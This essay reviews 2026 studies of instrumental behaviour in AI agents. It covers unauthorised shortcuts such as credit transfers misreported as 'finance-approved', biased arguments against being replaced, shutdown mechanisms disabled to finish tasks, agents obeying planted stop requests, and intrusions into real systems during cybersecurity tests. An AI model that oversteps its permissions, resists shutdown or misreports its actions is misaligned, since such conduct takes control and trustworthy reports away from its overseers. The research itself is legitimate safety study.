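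Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers give a model little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone, and may narrow the range of its replies. They add that a model could become less likely to *express* instrumental reasoning without losing whatever produces it. The prompts also make the rates hard to interpret. In one, an AI organising a climate conference learns that influential sceptics plan to attend, and the model must describe the AI's plans, including any steps that people might not notice at once, so a covert proposal is partly a response to the instructions.

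### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

InstrumentalEval measures only what a model writes about imaginary situations. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested what software agents do when a shortcut is available. In one of its seven tasks, an agent has to keep a cloud service running when its budget is about to run out. The agent can follow the official procedure, which is to scale services down and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval.

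The researchers ran ten models three times on every task under eight conditions, 1,680 runs in all. They identified shortcuts mainly by checking the state of the computer system afterwards, and found them in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The counts for each condition, some of which follow from the reported differences, are:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
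| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with a vague rule | 14 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents used it in 17 runs if it helped to finish the task and in only one if it didn't. This is close to Kenton and colleagues' test of agency, because the agents changed their behaviour when the researchers changed what an action would achieve. The effect of blocking the official route fits the same pattern. Dramatic, existential language made no difference, although it should have produced more shortcuts if the agents had been acting out stories about machines that fight for their existence.

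In 83 of the 86 runs, the record of the agent's actions and messages suggested that it took the shortcut to complete the task, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first. With the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some agents also misdescribed their actions, for example by calling an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

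Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Since reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training such models, it evidently doesn't determine how often they break rules. In a small follow-up with the official route blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18. So the agents do pursue their assigned task, but other training and a sentence in the prompt can strongly affect what they will do to complete it.

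### Favouring one's own role

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested language models for a preference for survival itself. They generated 1,000 scenarios comparing the AI system now in use with a replacement that scores better, by about two percentage points on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model advised against the switch as the current system but in favour of it as the replacement. The scores were the same both times, so a consistent judge would have a rate near zero.

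Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 without reasoning had the highest, at 77.7%. In the role of the current system, biased models often brought up switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs in the role of the replacement. The effect was strongest when the two systems' scores were close.

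This clearly shows that many models are inconsistent, but it is weaker evidence that they want to survive. A lawyer who argues for whichever client hires her is inconsistent in the same way without caring who wins. The models may have learned from human writing that people usually speak up for their own side.

The study compares two versions of one Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The ordinary version had a self-preservation rate of 76.6%, and the version trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length had a rate of 33.2%. The drop may come mostly from having time to think, which makes it easier to notice that the scores favour the replacement, rather than from outcome training changing what the model pursues. This explanation fits a second result, in which a smaller Qwen model's rate rose from 41.6% to 85.6% when the researchers switched its reasoning off, with no further training.

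### Resistance to shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known experiments on shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), they had models work through simple mathematics problems until the models received a warning that asking for the next one would shut down the machine. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on, up to 97% of the time in some conditions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives rates of 88% to 95% for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but argues that most of the results for other models count against widespread resistance, and notes that none of the models had to do significant harm to keep going.

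In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested that models resisted shutdown because their instructions conflicted. The user had asked for answers to all the problems and had also told the model to accept the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. In their experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of runs without advance instructions about a shutdown. (They counted even a look around the file system as non-compliance, so the other 93% were not all sabotage.) An advance instruction to comply raised the figure to 84%. When told that this instruction took priority over the mathematics, the model complied in all 1,000 runs, even if it was also told that a newer model would replace it. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown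 came after they had submitted their answers.

Schlatter's group had also tried clearer wording, including an instruction that accepting shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, this reduced resistance but didn't end it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their own environment and confirmed that it worked less well than their own. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because neither attributes the resistance mainly to a drive to survive. Palisade's explanation, in *Help keep AI under human control*, is that current training appears to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt.

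A critic commenting on the Google DeepMind study argued that pursuing the task is exactly what the theory of instrumental goals predicts. In the critic's view, a model that resists shutdown in order to finish its work fits Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and its compliance with a clear instruction shows only that it currently gives more weight to instructions. One of the study's authors distinguished the narrow claim that a model may resist because shutdown would prevent its current task from the general claim that reinforcement learning makes models preserve themselves whenever they have the choice. The author thought the narrow claim explained all the results. The critic saw no real difference, arguing that a model that thinks harder will notice that staying on is useful for nearly every task.

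The critic is right that the reasoning is the same, but whether a model resists shutdown to finish its task or to survive matters for what people can do about it. A model that resists only to finish its current task has no reason to resist once the task ends or the user withdraws it. These three models always complied after the answers were in, which suggests that they had resisted only for the task. A model that valued its own survival would have resisted then too, unless it was hiding that value or knew that the threat wasn't real. The last possibility is serious, since Gemini often considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

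*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) removes much of the ambiguity. Its method inserts a request to stop into a record of an agent's work and lets the model check a digital signature to confirm that the request comes from its authorised operator. The researchers tested seven models 63,000 times. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, another programming benchmark, and 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers. The highest single failure rate was 11.7%, for a small Qwen model on Terminal-Bench.

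Without the signature check, models usually failed more often to comply with requests to stop. Claude Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23.0%, and Qwen's rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. Part of this is sensible caution. An outsider could plant a false request in a file that the agent reads, so an agent that stops for anyone is less safe in this respect than one that considers who is asking. When the researchers planted 32 such requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 and Fable 5 obeyed one.

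Some agents kept working after they had confirmed the signature. In the developers' conversations, 60.8% of the failures came after a successful check, though these were less than 1% of all tests on those conversations. The most common stated reason, given in 25.8% of these cases, was that the task came first. In another 18.5%, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

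Christiano's argument suggests testing agents by cancelling a task halfway through. One of the six kinds of request in this study, a message that the team had cancelled the task, comes close to that test. It produced the least non-compliance on all three sets of tests. In the developers' conversations, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. Most of these agents seem to take their goal from the user and give it up when the user does, whereas a plain request to stop leaves the goal in place, so an agent can keep pursuing it.

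### How hard do models try?

Shutdown tests mostly look for too much goal pursuit, but models can also pursue a goal too little. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities towards a goal that somebody gives them. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{random result}}.$$

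Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give a tower of 15 centimetres, and choosing as well as its measuring skill allows would give one of 18. The model builds a tower of 17 centimetres, which is two-thirds of the way from 15 to 18, so its score is 2/3. Unlike MacDermott and colleagues' measure, this one separates a lack of effort from a lack of ability, so a clumsy model can score 1 if it does as well as its skills allow.

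To estimate those skills, the researchers tested each model on the parts of a task separately. When asked only to estimate a block's height, models took several noisy measurements and averaged them. When measuring was only the first step in building a tower, every model took fewer measurements. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to measure a fairly stable property of each model.

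Most of the models dated from 2024, and Everitt and colleagues left out systems with extended reasoning because those systems often made up the environment's responses. The study therefore can't show how outcome training affects effort, but it does show that a model can fail to make full use of a skill even when told to use it. The researchers point out that this may reflect a competing goal from training, such as keeping answers short.

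Arghal and colleagues tested how a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigated small mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it was responding to the structure of the task. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. So it mostly treated the key as a means of reaching the goal, but partly as something to pick up whether or not it was needed. Probes of the model's activations could recover a rough map of the maze and a plan of several moves. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activations contained less information about the wider map and more about the next move.

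In *Instrumental Choices*, models took the key and the shortcut far less often when these were useless, but still took them sometimes. This is what one would expect if the models combine some real means-end reasoning with habits learned from text in which keys open doors.

### Do failures look like goals or noise?

If outcome training gave models goals that their developers didn't intend, their failures should tend to point the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and dividing its errors into two parts:

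$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Incoherence is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, because its errors are all bias, and close to 1 for a model whose wrong answers vary at random, because its errors are mostly variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. This pattern also held among repeated attempts at the same question, so it can't be explained entirely by harder questions taking longer. Larger Qwen models made fewer errors, both coherent and incoherent. Their remaining errors became more coherent on easy questions but, if anything, less coherent on the hardest. The researchers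 conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Their evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Science questions offer few opportunities to pursue a goal, so scattered wrong answers to them are weak evidence of what a model would do with money or a server. Incoherence is also measured as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Averaging several answers can remove much of the variance, but it leaves the bias, which is the model's consistent error. If a model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06, its incoherence is 60%. Averaging six independent answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the incoherence to 20%.

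In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This may be better evidence about imitation than about goals, because the networks trained only on the program's correct steps and never on the positions their own mistakes led to. Barto and Dietterich described the same weakness in the imitation-trained car. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly helps with recovery after a mistake, so networks that learned from results might have had less variance.

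The most important limit, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believed developers had rewarded the right thing. If a reward is wrong, they expect that error to dominate as models improve, because better models will reliably do what the reward favoured. Their results therefore make it look less likely that a model will develop a goal unrelated to its training, but the danger from badly chosen rewards remains about the same.

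### Imitation and reward as causes

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, models from several companies entered real outside systems. Anthropic's September assessment of its own cases found that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had recklessly pursued their assigned task. If that assessment is right, the incidents resemble the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* more than attempts to survive.

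In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio proposes two causes for these behaviours. In pretraining, models learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and self-preservation and control are common themes in that text. Reinforcement learning then makes whatever earned a reward more likely, and the trained model keeps acting as if rewards were still being given. When the reward is human approval, this favours flattery and hiding things from the people who rate the answers. Bengio expects misbehaviour to become more severe as models get better at finding ways to reach their goals, unless developers change how they train them.

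Imitation is probably the better explanation for what models *say*. OLMo-3 gave instrumental replies to a quarter of the tasks before any reinforcement learning, and long outcome training reduced that share. The self-preservation study's results are also consistent with a model that has learned to argue for its assigned side.

Reward seems the more likely explanation for what agents *do*, since they use a shortcut when it helps and ignore existential language. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that Palisade's researchers suggest that rewarding correct answers in mathematics and coding may teach models to work around obstacles. This would link the useful effect of outcome training, better recovery from failed steps, to the harmful one. But none of the studies of agents' actions compared the same model before and after outcome training. A model without this training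 might take the same shortcuts, because people under deadlines take them and write about it, and models learn from that text. Running *Instrumental Choices* on the sixteen copies of OLMo-3 would test this with fairly few resources, if the early copies are capable enough to attempt the tasks.

The evidence on Bengio's forecast is mixed. The larger OLMo-3 model gave more instrumental replies than the smaller one at both stages where the researchers tested it, as he would expect. But longer training reduced such replies, and several of the most capable models had some of the lowest rates in the shutdown and shortcut tests. Failures could still become more severe even if they are rare, because a failure does more damage when the system is more capable and has more access.

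*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) examined how strong the evidence from such experiments is. It rated 19 studies of eight properties, including agency, strategic deception and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended job). For each study, three authors separately judged whether it measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The paper concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate that the risk is small.

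No study met the reviewers' standard for a stronger judgement that a property was present. One study met it for a judgement against a property, situational awareness, but the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The reviewers also suspect that their sample contains too many striking positive results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention. The studies were weakest at showing that their results would carry over to real use, and none earned the top rating for this. *Instrumental Choices* and *ShutdownMod* improve on this with ordinary office tasks and real developers' conversations, though both still use sandboxes or replayed records. The reviewers note that strong evidence for the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get responsibly, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI would escape gives it a real chance to do so. The 2026 incidents involved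 real systems, but they were accidents, with no comparison group that could show whether outcome training was the cause.
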